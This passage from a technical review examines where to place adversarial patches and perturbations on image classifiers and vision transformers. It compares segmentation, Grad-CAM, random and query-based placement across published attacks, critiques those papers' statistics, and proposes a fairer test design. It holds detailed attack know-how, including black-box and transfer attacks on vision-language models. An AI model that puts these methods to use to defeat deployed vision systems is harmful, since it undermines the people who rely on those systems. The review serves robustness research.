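Kimhi and colleagues also overstate the size of their smallest patches, writing that a 10-pixel patch covers barely 2% of the image. It covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%; a patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide. For the 10-pixel patch on ResNet-18, they report success rates of 27% for placement by segmentation, 18% for random placement and 14% for the fixed position.

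### The best location as a ceiling

On 84% of images, at least one of the thousands of positions tried for the 50-pixel "Plate" patch fooled ResNet-50. Segmentation-guided placement, which tries only one position per image, succeeded on 46%. An attacker could reach 84% only by querying the model repeatedly, so that figure is a ceiling for placement rules.

The success rates for random placement and the best location can be used to estimate how many positions work on a vulnerable image. Let $q_i$ be the share of positions at which the patch fools the model on image i. Random placement succeeds at a rate equal to the average of $q_i$ over all images, and the best location succeeds on every image where $q_i$ is above zero. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the average share of positions that work on images where at least one position works. For "Plate" this is 39/84, or 46%, so the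 patch works at many positions on a typical vulnerable image.

The next table gives the same calculation for the other patches with both figures available, all on ResNet-50. It also shows how far the segmentation rule closes the gap between random placement and the best location.

| Patch | Random (%) | Segmentation-guided (%) | Best location (%) | Share of gap closed | Working positions on vulnerable images |
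|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 39 | 46 | 84 | 16% | 46% |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 32 | 36 | 94 | 6% | 34% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 19 | 21 | 79 | 3% | 24% |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 19 | 22 | 82 | 5% | 23% |

The "Guitar" patch does worse than the "Plate" patch at a random position but better at the best one. How much a good location helps therefore varies between finished patches.

A second random try could help as much as the segmentation rule. Suppose that on the 84% of images where "Plate" can succeed, the shares $q_i$ were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One random try would then fool the model on 42% of images, close to the measured 39%, and two tries would fool it on 56%. But the patch may work almost everywhere on some images and almost nowhere on the others, in which case a second try would add little. The attacker also has to query the model to learn whether the first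 try failed, while segmentation-guided placement doesn't need that query.

The ceilings are less certain than the success rates for the rules. The journal version gives the same ceilings, 84% and 94%, for the 2,000 images and for the preliminary test on 50. If they came from the 50 images, the standard error for "Plate" would be about 5 points. Kimhi and colleagues also chose these two patches because they had the highest ceilings of the ten. The other eight ranged from 76% to 83%.

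The confidence figures contradict each other. With the 50-pixel "Plate" patch, ResNet-50's confidence in the true label fell by an average of 0.62 at the most damaging position on each image, but by 0.63 at a random position and 0.69 under segmentation-guided placement. No rule can lower confidence more on average than the most damaging position does on the same images, so the figures must come from different samples or calculations.

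### Why finding the object is not enough

Segmentation shows where the object is, but not which part of it matters to the classifier. If an object is much larger than the patch and the segmentation network is confident about all of it, every square inside the outline scores close to the maximum. The rule then has almost no basis for preferring a dog's head to its flank. When Kimhi and colleagues compared the maps, the most vulnerable positions were mostly on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. They give a dog's head as an example of an especially vulnerable part.

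The segmentation network adds its own errors. Its training data, PASCAL VOC, has 20 object classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, so it may treat an unfamiliar object as background. In a picture with several objects, it may also favour one unrelated to the label.

A patch can also work without covering the object. Kimhi and colleagues suggest that a patch on the background may succeed by acting as a new object. PatchMap has no plain grey square for comparison, so its results don't show how much of a patch's effect comes from hiding the object and how much comes from the adversarial pattern.

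The experiment also doesn't show whether a model's own gradients would find better positions than segmentation does. Two journal reviewers raised saliency-based alternatives, and one asked for a direct comparison with them. Kimhi and colleagues declined, arguing that a rule without optimisation should not compete with methods that optimise. They estimated that segmentation adds about 40% to the running time and Grad-CAM 50% to 60%, so computation was not much of an obstacle.

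### Would the map look the same for a vision transformer?

All five models in the original comparison are convolutional. The journal version adds CLIP but does not specify whether CLIP's image encoder was a transformer. On CLIP, segmentation-guided placement of the 50-pixel "Plate" patch reached 47%, compared with 44% for random placement. The journal version lists vision transformers among the models planned for a second release.

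A ViT would probably need a finer search grid, given how much a one-pixel shift weakened the finished patches in Gu and colleagues' test. Testing every pixel position for a 50-pixel patch would take 30,625 runs per image, about four times as many as a two-pixel grid requires. Depending on its alignment, the patch would completely cover between four and nine of the squares into which the ViT divides the image. A good rule for a ViT might therefore have to choose the alignment as well as the part of the image. The ready-made patches may be less sensitive to alignment than Gu and colleagues' patches, which were fitted to one image and one position.

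### Grad-CAM is not self-attention

Grad-CAM produces a map of the regions that support a chosen label. It starts from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears at every position. If $A^k$ is the k-th feature map, with u by v positions, and $y^c$ is the model's score for class c, the method computes

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big)$$

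The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of feature k on the class score, and M is the finished map. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.5 and another has −0.25. A position where their activations are 3 and 0 gets a value of 1.5. A position where they are 1 and 4 has a weighted sum of −0.5, which is replaced by 0 because it is negative.

Grad-CAM is a gradient method, although writers often call its output an attention map. *Seeing Isn't Believing* describes its Grad-CAM placement as attention-guided, but it computes the map on ResNet-50, which has no self-attention. Grad-CAM gives each position a single value that changes with the class, whereas self-attention weights link pairs of tokens and do not depend on the label. A researcher can apply Grad-CAM to a ViT by treating the token vectors of one layer as feature maps, but the method still relies on gradients, so its success would not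 show that ranking patches by the attention they receive works.

### Grad-CAM placement on traffic signs and photographs

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, the advantage of Grad-CAM placement on German traffic signs varied widely across three vision transformers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Patch width | Random | Centre | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32 | 1.3 | 41.5 | 89.5 |
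| ViT-B/32 | 32 | 11.1 | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 32 | 13.9 | 56.0 | 90.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 | 3.7 | 77.0 | 98.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64 | 36.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64 | 13.7 | 96.3 | 97.0 |

Grad-CAM beat random placement by at least 58 points in every row. Its lead over placing the patch at the centre ranged from less than 1 point to 48. The sign is roughly at the centre of these images, so in three of the six rows aiming at the sign did almost as well as Grad-CAM.

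The results on ImageNet are less consistent. With a 32-pixel patch on ViT-B/32, placing the patch at the centre gave 98.0%, while placing it with Grad-CAM gave only 33.4%. On ViT-B/16, the centre gave 96.7%, Grad-CAM 98.4%, and random placement 2.7%.

Two tables in the paper also give different results for what appears to be the same experiment, with a 64-pixel patch on ViT-B/16. The main comparison gives success rates of 87.91% at random positions and 79.89% at the centre, while a later test of the training losses gives 97.91% and 99.89%. The differences are exactly 10 and 20 points, so they could be typing errors. Both tables give 99.99% for Grad-CAM, so its lead over random placement is 12 points in the first and 2 in the second. In the later test, a generator trained only to cause the wrong label did slightly worse with Grad-CAM placement (73.8%) than at random positions (74.4%) or the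 centre (75.6%).

A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a patch's location from the effect of how the patch generator was trained. The generator is a neural network, and the published training procedure places each of its patches at the Grad-CAM peak. Patches tested elsewhere may therefore fail because the network never learned to make patches for those locations.

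### Matching the training location

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, had already separated these two effects on ResNet-50. They used a gradient-based saliency map to train patches at high-saliency, low-saliency or random locations, then tested each kind of patch at all three kinds of location. They trained each patch to make the model predict one particular wrong label, and some labels were much easier to produce than others. The table gives average success rates in per cent for the 15 labels of intermediate difficulty.

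| Trained at | Tested at high saliency | Tested at random | Tested at low saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High saliency | 88.8 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| Random locations | 89.7 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Low saliency | 72.9 | 65.3 | 88.5 |

Patches trained for low-saliency locations did about as well there as patches trained for high-saliency locations did in theirs. For the 15 hardest labels, they did slightly better, at 49.7% against 47.5%. A low-saliency location was therefore not much of a disadvantage once the patch's content suited it. Gu and colleagues' position tests on DeiT suggest the same for patches optimised in place.

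For a patch trained at random locations, placing it at a high-saliency location instead of a random one raised success by 1.2 points on the easiest labels, 5.6 on the middle ones and 7.8 on the hardest. Fendley and colleagues judged the gain not statistically significant and recommended random placement because it was nearly as good and much simpler.

A rough calculation from their published spreads, which treats the labels as independent, gives a gain of about 1.4 standard errors for the easiest and hardest groups and 3.6 for the middle one. Sorting labels by success makes the spread within each group artificially small, so 3.6 overstates the certainty. Still, a modest real gain seems more likely than none, and it would be similar in size to the gain from segmentation in PatchMap.

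### Choosing a location that also hides the patch

Some attackers want a patch that people will not notice, so the most vulnerable location may not suit them. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, score each possible square by dividing its Grad-CAM value for the true label by an estimate of how easily people would see a change there:

$$G(W)=\sum_{u\in W}\frac{M(u)}{\mathrm{Sens}(u)},\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(u)=\frac{1}{\sigma(u)+\lambda}$$

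Here σ(u) measures how much neighbouring pixels vary, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Visual sensitivity is high in smooth areas and low in textured ones. Ignoring λ, an area of sky with a Grad-CAM value of 0.9 and a variation of 0.1 scores 0.09 per pixel. An area of grass with a Grad-CAM value of 0.5 and a variation of 0.4 scores 0.20, so the attacker would choose the grass even though the model relies on it less.

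The attack then starts from the original pixels in the chosen square and changes them while preserving their basic colour. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it made the smallest Swin transformer predict "toaster" in 99.6% of cases and the base version in 99.4%. In a user study, 28 participants correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a version of PGD confined to a patch.

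These results are weak evidence about the location rule, because a better location could hardly have raised the success rate. The patch was 84 pixels wide and covered 14% of the image, and older attacks with visible patches of that size also succeeded on at least 97.9% of images on both Swin models.

The patch was hard to see mostly because of how the attack changes pixels. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their update rule with the standard optimiser Adam, success on the base Swin model rose slightly, to 100%, but the change inside the patch became more than nine times as large on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. In their numerical tests, they also varied the patch size, the number of steps and the weight on visibility, but not the location rule. Smaller patches would test the location rule better, since a patch covering 2% of the image succeeded only 72.2% of the time.

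*InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, tests location more directly. It slides a plain grey square along the image border, picks the position where the square most reduces the match between the image and its correct description, and then optimises the real patch there. The study also gives the rival attacks the same location, so differences between them reflect the patches and not their placement. But the grey square, like any blank replacement, measures only the harm from covering part of the picture.

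## Attacks without gradients: finding patches by querying the model

An attacker who can only query a model cannot see its attention weights or gradients, and has to work out which patches matter from its outputs. Researchers have tested several methods on vision transformers, including random search, evolving a rectangle, removing noise one patch at a time, and searching for coarse patterns in every patch. None of these methods ranks patches by attention. A few other query attacks use attention maps from models whose internals are accessible, but no experiment on them shows that attention picks better regions than random selection.

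### Random search compared with gradients

Patch-RS is a random search that makes a random change to the patch, queries the model and keeps the change if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour. Lovisotto and colleagues used it as a baseline for Attention-Fool. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a 16-pixel patch on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Model | No attack | Patch-RS | PGD with momentum |
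|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| ViT-Ti | 73.5 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 49.8 | 3.1 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 57.3 | 16.8 |

On DeiT-B, the PGD attack beat Patch-RS by 40.5 points, about 15 times the lead of attention over random choice in the Patch-Fool experiment. This gap measures the benefit of having gradients, not of choosing a location by attention. The PGD attack in the table used only the cross-entropy loss, with no attention term, and it also beat Patch-RS by 21.8 points on ResNet-50, which has no self-attention.

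Both attacks probably put the patch in the same place, since Lovisotto and colleagues kept it in the top left corner for the whole experiment and mention no exception for Patch-RS. If Patch-RS could move the patch, it did worse despite having that option.

PGD had more information to work with than Patch-RS. Each of its 250 steps uses the slope of the loss with respect to all 768 pixel values in the patch. An attacker who measured those slopes by changing one value at a time would need 769 queries per step, or 192,250 in total. Practical query attacks avoid most of these queries by using rougher information. Lovisotto and colleagues give no query limit for Patch-RS alongside these results, so the gap between its results and PGD's is hard to interpret. They conclude that attacks without gradients are not a viable way to exploit the weakness in attention weights. That may be too strong, since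 Patch-RS still caused about three quarters of the damage that PGD did on ViT-Ti.

### Evolving a rectangle

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced DevoPatch, which needs only the model's predicted label. The attacker takes a second image from another class and copies a rectangle of it onto the same position in the original. Four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, describe the entire attack.

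The search starts with ten large rectangles that already change the label, and tries to shrink them. At each step it combines the smallest rectangle found so far with the difference between two others:

$$v_{\mathrm{new}}=v_{\mathrm{best}}+(v_a-v_b)+\kappa$$

Each v lists a rectangle's four coordinates, and κ adds −1, 0 or 1 to each at random. Suppose the smallest rectangle runs from row 60, column 50 to row 150, column 160, and covers 19.7% of a 224 by 224 image. If the difference between the other two is (6, 2, −7, −1), the new rectangle runs from row 66, column 52 to row 143, column 159 and covers 16.4%. The attack then queries the model once to check whether the new rectangle still changes the label. If it does, and it is smaller than the largest of the ten, it replaces that one.

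Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image to cause any error and 50,000 to force a chosen label. DevoPatch succeeded on all 1,000 images in both tests on ViT-B. This is unsurprising, because the search starts only from rectangles that already change the label, and if random rectangles keep failing, the attacker replaces almost the whole picture with the second image. The area of the final rectangle is more informative. It averaged 13.84% of the image for any error, equal in area to about 27 grid patches, and 25.99% for a chosen label. The search reached its smallest rectangle after about 1,300 queries in both tests.

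Under the same limit, Patch-RS caused an error on only 42.1% of images, but the test put it at a disadvantage in two ways. First, it had to use an 84-pixel square, or 14.06% of the area, on every image. DevoPatch could use a larger rectangle on difficult images and a smaller one on easy images, so only the average areas were similar. Second, Patch-RS was designed to use the model's scores, but Chen and colleagues gave it artificial scores derived from the model's labels. These scores stay the same until the label changes, so they don't show partial progress.

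The average query counts can also be misleading. Patch-RS averaged 6,152 queries on ViT-B, but it appears from the published figures that this average counts each failed attack as the full 10,000 queries. If so, its successful attacks averaged about 860 queries, fewer than DevoPatch needed to reach its smallest rectangle.

At this size, much of the damage may come simply from hiding part of the picture. An older method, MPA, uses reinforcement learning to choose the position and size of a single-coloured rectangle. It fooled ViT-B on 98.2% of images with rectangles that covered 14.32% of the image on average, although it used all 10,000 queries. When Chen and colleagues ran DevoPatch on ResNet-152, the rectangles covered 13.5% to 15.3% of the image with plain colours and 10.0% with natural images. The best place for a large rectangle may therefore be a poor guide to where to put one small,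 optimised patch.

DevoPatch also cannot separate the effect of a patch's location from the effect of its content, because moving the rectangle hides a different part of the original image and reveals a different part of the second image. The attacker learns which combinations of location and content work, but not whether a location would work with different content.

### Removing noise patch by patch

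*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents PAR, a method that removes noise from the parts of an image where it is unnecessary. The attacker first adds random noise to the whole image until the label changes, then divides the image into 16 blocks, each 56 pixels wide. PAR picks the block with the most noise, restores its original pixels and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, the block stays clean. Otherwise, PAR puts the noise back. It then moves on to the next block. Once it has tried every block, it halves the block width and repeats these steps on the remaining noise, down to a width of 7 pixels.

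Shi and colleagues based PAR on a measure of how much each patch's noise matters. They multiply the noise in one patch by a factor between 0 and 1, leave the rest unchanged and find the smallest factor at which the model still misclassifies the image. A value of 0 means the noise in that patch is unnecessary, while 1 means that any reduction restores the correct label. The values varied widely between patches on a small ViT. Measuring each one to within 1% by repeated halving would take about seven queries, or 1,372 for all 196 patches. PAR instead uses one query per block, which gives a yes-or-no result.

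The query counts show how quickly this narrows the search. On ViT-S/16, PAR used an average of 49.9 queries when it stopped at 28-pixel blocks, 120.9 at 14-pixel blocks and 247.0 at 7-pixel blocks. Every block that still needs its noise splits into four, so about half of the 16 original blocks must have come clean in the first round. By the same calculation, noise remained in about 32 of the 256 blocks of 14 pixels, or 12% of the image, before the last round. (This ignores any queries spent on finding the initial noise.)

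That 12% is not necessarily the most vulnerable part of the image. As PAR cleans more blocks, the error depends more on the remaining noise, so a block that PAR could have cleaned early may become essential later. The order therefore matters, but ranking blocks by noise gives little guidance at first because the initial noise is about equally strong everywhere. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues varied the block sizes but did not compare this order with a random one.

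On ImageNet images, PAR reduced the median Euclidean length (L2) of the noise on ViT-S/16 from 96.25 to 15.10. It also gave other attacks a better starting point. Boundary Attack, which shrinks the noise evenly across the image, reached a median of 21.52 on its own and 11.09 after PAR. PAR also helped on a convolutional network, ResNet-101, where it lowered Boundary Attack's median from 16.25 to 7.29. Shi and colleagues do not state the query limit for these comparisons, but they allowed 1,000 or 3,000 queries in related tests.

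### Searching for coarse patterns in every patch

AdvViT, the attack in Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, makes the search easier by reducing the number of values the attacker must choose in each patch, rather than by selecting patches. It divides the image into 16×16-pixel patches and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes each patch as a sum of waves. The attack changes only the nine lowest frequencies in each colour channel, so it searches over 27 numbers per patch instead of 768, or 5,292 instead of 150,528 across the whole image.

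AdvViT favours some patches over others, mainly to make the changes harder to see. It weights each patch by how much its pixel values vary, so textured patches receive larger changes than smooth ones. Using only the model's predicted labels, the attack looks for the pattern that changes the label with the smallest overall perturbation. It improves the pattern by trying small random adjustments, and one query is enough to check whether an adjusted pattern still causes an error at the current perturbation size.

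An attack counts as successful if the L2 length of the perturbation is below 5.0. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the image, this limit allows a change of about 3.3/255 to each pixel value. If the attacker changes only one grid patch, it allows about 46/255 per value, which rules out most of the free patch attacks in earlier experiments. The success rates therefore cannot be compared with results for Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool.

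AdvViT+, a version of AdvViT with an improved search method, succeeded against DeiT-Ti on 84% of 100 images, DeiT-S on 72% and DeiT-B on 60%. Zhou and colleagues gave every method in the comparison the same number of queries, and their tuning experiments allowed 4,000 queries. PAR succeeded on only 17% of images against DeiT-S, but it usually stops after a few hundred queries and works best as a starting point for other attacks.

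Weighting patches by texture helped on some models. Without the weights, success was 81% on DeiT-Ti, 63% on DeiT-S and 60% on DeiT-B. With only 100 images, the 9-point gain on DeiT-S is about 1.4 standard errors. The gain on the smallest Swin transformer was clearer, from 52% to 70%, or about 2.7 standard errors. A texture map requires no queries, gradients or second model, so an attention map would be worth obtaining only if it worked better.

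Zhou and colleagues also found that squares matching the ViT grid worked best. On DeiT-Ti, the average L2 length was 3.18 for 16-pixel squares, 3.65 for 8-pixel squares and 3.70 for 20-pixel squares. They intended to change the same share of frequencies at every size, but that would mean 1.5 frequencies per side in the 8-pixel squares and 3.75 in the 20-pixel squares. Rounding must have altered the share, which may account for some of the difference.

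| Attack | How it chooses the location | Feedback | Queries | Result on a ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | Apparently fixed in the top left corner | Scores | No limit given with the result | 49.8% robust accuracy on ViT-B |
| DevoPatch | Evolves the corners of a rectangle | Labels | Up to 10,000, or 50,000 to force a label | 100% success on ViT-B, with 13.84% of the image covered |
| PAR | Cleans the noisiest block not yet tried | Labels | About 247 used on ViT-S/16 | Median L2 noise cut from 96.25 to 15.10 on ViT-S/16 |
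| AdvViT+ | Changes every patch, weighted by texture | Labels | Up to 4,000 in tuning tests | 84% success on DeiT-Ti at an L2 limit of 5.0 |

### Borrowing attention from other models

An attacker who cannot read the target's attention can compute an attention map on an accessible model instead. For example, *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a ViT's class-token attention with a Grad-CAM map from VGG-16, a convolutional network, and uses the result to train a generator of adversarial images. The training pushes the generator toward concentrating its changes where the combined map is high.

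The attack, called JAD, may change any pixel value by up to 16/255 and use up to 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, it fooled ViT-S on 96.3% of images with an average of 15.8 queries, and DeiT-B on 97.2% with an average of 1.0. The DeiT-B average means that the first image the attacker submitted almost always worked, so this result mainly shows how well attacks learned on other models carry over to DeiT-B.

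JAD uses attention only during training. When the attack runs, no attention map restricts which parts of the image it can change. Li and colleagues tried adding attention guidance at this stage, using maps from a different type of model than the target. In some experiments, the attack succeeded less often with this guidance than without it. They suggest that the maps directed changes to regions the target did not rely on. They do not give success rates for these tests, but the result is a reason not to assume that a map from another type of model will help.

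The published tests of JAD's training method varied the size of the region the generator could change, but did not compare that region with a random one of the same size, so they do not isolate the effect of attention either. On CIFAR-10, JAD succeeded on 80.9% of images when the generator could change the whole image during training, 74.5% when it could change half and 59.3% when it could change a quarter. The best result, 88.3%, came from shrinking the permitted region gradually.

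Li and colleagues also varied how strongly training rewarded agreement with the attention map. A weight of 5 gave the highest success rate, larger weights generally did worse, and a weight of 1 did worse than no attention reward. The map may therefore help at the right weight, but a texture map or a blob in the centre of the image might have helped as much. In a separate test, generating five candidate images per step instead of one raised success from 72.9% to 92.9%, so ordinary trial and error made a large difference.

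JAD also doesn't make clear what it counts as a query. In the main description, the attacker scores several candidates at each step by querying the target. In the step-by-step algorithm, the attacker estimates the direction of each change on accessible models and queries the target once per round. If the algorithm is accurate, the low query counts exclude most of the search, which runs on other models, and comparing them with the counts for attacks that have no accessible model would be misleading.

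An earlier evolutionary attack came closer to testing selection directly. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) compared the same kind of search with and without an attention map that limited which pixels could change. With the map, the search found adversarial images with much less noise, no matter how many generations it ran.

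Restricting the search to any smaller region reduces both the number of pixels that can contain noise and the number of options to explore. A random region of the same size would have both advantages, so doing better than a whole-image search doesn't show whether the choice of region helped. The sparse version of Patch-Fool left the same question open when it did better with 16 permitted patches than with the whole image.

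### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments isolates the rule for choosing patches. To do so, researchers would need to run one query attack on the same images several times, changing only the region it may alter. The benefit of a map at a limit of Q queries is

$$B(Q)=A(S_{\mathrm{map}},\,Q-c)-A(S_{\mathrm{random}},\,Q)$$

where A is the share of images on which the attack succeeds in a given region, and c is the number of queries spent on obtaining the map. A map from an accessible model has c = 0, although the attacker has to find or train that model. Altering each patch in turn has c = 197, which leaves 803 of 1,000 queries for the attack itself.

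Attackers can also estimate gradient saliency from a model's outputs. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) reports that maps made this way raised the success of transfer attacks by 1.4% on average. A test of query attacks would have to count the queries used to make such a map towards the query limit.

The regions should have the same number of patches, the same limit on each pixel, and a similar layout. Layout should be matched because high-attention patches may lie next to each other, and an attack may work better or worse on connected patches than on scattered ones, wherever they are in the image. Moving the high-attention region to a random part of the image would preserve its shape. Other useful comparisons are a texture map like AdvViT's and the segmentation rule from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*.

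The search inside the region has to stay the same, including the starting pattern, the kinds of changes it tries and the rule for accepting them. DevoPatch would need modification because moving its rectangle also changes the content. The random version should also include restarts, in which the attacker abandons a region that is not working and uses the remaining queries on another.

Researchers should publish the success rate at several query limits, since a map could help at 100 queries and make no difference at 5,000. A single average query count is hard to interpret because methods of counting differ, even within one study. DevoPatch's average counts queries until the rectangle stops shrinking, while the average for Patch-RS in the same study appears to include failed attacks, counted at the full query limit.

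The test also needs around 4,400 images per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in success rate at the 5% significance level, if about half the attacks succeed. With 100 images, as in the AdvViT experiments, the difference would have to be about 20 points. Testing both rules on the same images and using a paired test should reduce these numbers.

Such a test would require 8.8 million runs of the model, with 1,000 queries per image for each of two rules on 4,400 images. At the speed Touvron and colleagues measured for DeiT-S, these runs would take only about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor.

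## Attacks that transfer between models: random regions and borrowed attention

When an attacker prepares a perturbation on a surrogate model, the main risk is that it overfits, relying on features of the surrogate that the target does not share. Some attacks reduce this risk by updating different random regions at each step. Others use one model's attention to choose which regions to perturb in an attack on another. In the most direct comparison so far, perturbing high-attention regions did about two percentage points better than perturbing random ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

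### A random subset of patches at each step

The case for choosing patches at random goes back to PatchOut, an attack that Wei, Chen and colleagues designed to reduce overfitting (*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, 2021). At each step, PatchOut selects a new random set of the 196 grid patches, gives the surrogate an image perturbed only in those patches, and updates the perturbation there.

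PatchOut worked best when it updated 130 patches at each of 10 steps. Each patch then has a 66% chance of being updated at each step, so almost every patch changes by the end. With only 10 patches per step, about 59% of the patches would never change, which helps explain why small subsets made weak attacks. PatchOut therefore varies which patches are updated together at each step, rather than where the finished perturbation goes, so the attack cannot depend on one particular combination.

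Wei and colleagues tested PatchOut on 2,000 images with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255 per pixel value. They combined it with a term that rewards larger perturbations and with Pay No Attention, a method that treats the attention weights as constants when computing gradients. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

| Components | Other ViTs | Ordinary convolutional networks | Robustly trained convolutional networks |
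|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| Pay No Attention | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| Pay No Attention and the size term | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PatchOut alone added 8 points against other ViTs but only about 2 against convolutional networks. On top of the other two components, it added 9.5 points against ViTs and 10 to 14 against convolutional networks.

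The ablation is good evidence for varying the patches, but not for choosing them at random rather than by attention. It compared random subsets with the full set of patches, not with 130 patches ranked by attention or gradients. A fixed ranking would pick the same patches at every step. An attacker could use attention and still vary the patches by sampling them at random, with a higher probability for high-attention patches.

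### How much of a surrogate's attention carries over

Pay No Attention improved transfer more than PatchOut did. Lovisotto and colleagues strengthened white-box attacks by targeting attention scores, but here the attack transferred better when it ignored how attention responds to the perturbation. Wei and colleagues concluded that this response is highly specific to each model. Their method still uses the attention weights, so the result does not rule out using a map of those weights on the clean image to attack another model.

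Wei and colleagues also reported results for ATA, an older attack that uses the surrogate's Grad-CAM map to choose which regions to disrupt. ATA fooled other ViTs on less than 4% of images, while the basic attack it builds on fooled them on at least 20%. They attributed the failure to large differences between ViTs in which regions matter, but did not measure those differences. Unsuitable settings could also explain a result so far below the basic attack's.

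Later work added randomness inside the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that randomly dropping a few of the surrogate's blocks raised average success across 13 target models. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes an attack that randomly drops attention weights and shuffles attention maps between heads. Shuffling helped, which the paper attributes to different heads having learned similar regions of interest. This is some evidence that a map averaged over heads contains a stable signal, at least within one model.

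Other researchers replaced random choice with a measure of importance. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, scale each token's gradient according to the length of its vector, on the theory that longer vectors mark more meaningful content. They report success rates 10.9% higher on convolutional networks and 7.2% higher on ViTs than those of an earlier method, Adaptive Token Tuning. But the published formula does the opposite of what the text describes. If $\hat\alpha_i$ is the length of token i's vector, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gradient is multiplied by

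$$s_i=\gamma+\lambda(1-\hat\alpha_i)$$

When γ and λ are both 0.5, the longest vector gets a factor of 0.5 and the shortest gets 1. If the formula matches the code, the attack favours the tokens it treats as less important. Length is also a doubtful measure of importance, because in some models the longest vectors represent patches of plain background. The attack also smooths the perturbation, so its overall success doesn't show which tokens to favour.

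### Random crops

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses random crops to attack vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. At each step, its method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the image, enlarges it to full size and changes it so that the surrogate models' representation of it becomes more like that of a chosen target picture.

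In their ablations, most attacks failed without cropping the attacked image, while cropping the target picture made little difference. When they cropped neither, the similarity between the attacked image and the target, as measured by the surrogates, was higher than under any other scheme, but the attack transferred worst. The extra similarity came from overfitting to the surrogates.

Random crops include the centre of an image more often than its edges. M-Attack's crops cover at least half the image. A square crop of half the area is 71% as wide as the image, so it always includes the middle 41% of the width and height. Every square crop therefore contains the central 17% of the image, while few contain a given corner. Li and colleagues found that the perturbation became most refined near the centre, where the main object in a photograph usually is. M-Attack may owe part of its success to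 this preference for the centre, so an attention-guided method that beats it may or may not also beat a uniform random choice.

### Unstable gradients

Two heavily overlapping crops of the same image can have almost unrelated gradients in a ViT. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They kept the target fixed, drew pairs of crops and compared the gradients on the shared pixels using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal.

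The similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area dropped under 80% of the total area the two crops covered. Two crops of equal size reach 80% when one is shifted sideways by one ninth of its width. In M-Attack itself, where the target crop also changes, the similarity between successive steps was close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues trace the instability to the ViT's grid. A shift changes which pixels fall into each token, which changes the attention weights and, through them, the gradients of all tokens. A few pixels also have much larger gradients than the rest, so missing them changes the result a lot. In ResNet-50, the gradient pattern stayed consistent when crops overlapped heavily. Gu and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity to small shifts when they moved finished patches on DeiT.

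This may explain why gradient saliency was a good guide for choosing patches on ResNets but a poor one on DeiT in the Patch-Fool experiment. If a ViT's gradient depends on exactly how the image aligns with the patch grid, a patch ranking based on one gradient may reflect that alignment more than any lasting weakness. The problem should be worse for transfer attacks, because the target model may divide the image into patches of a different size.

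But Zhao and colleagues did not rank patches, and orthogonal gradients can still give the same ranking. For example, a patch with two pixel values might have gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 in one crop and −0.1 and −0.3 in another. The two gradients are orthogonal, but both have an average absolute value of 0.2. Gradient saliency discards the signs and averages over 768 values, so it may be much steadier than the gradient itself. A simple test would be to compute the saliency of every patch under several small shifts and check how much the order changes.

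Averaging over crops makes the gradient steadier. If the gradient from one crop has variance σ² and the crop-specific parts of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging over ten crops with a correlation of 0.1 reduces the variance to 19% of its original value. In practice, the revised attack, which averages over crops and also varies the target less, raised the similarity between steps from near zero to about 0.2. An attacker ranking patches by gradients could average the saliency scores over crops in the same way.

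### Choosing regions by another model's attention

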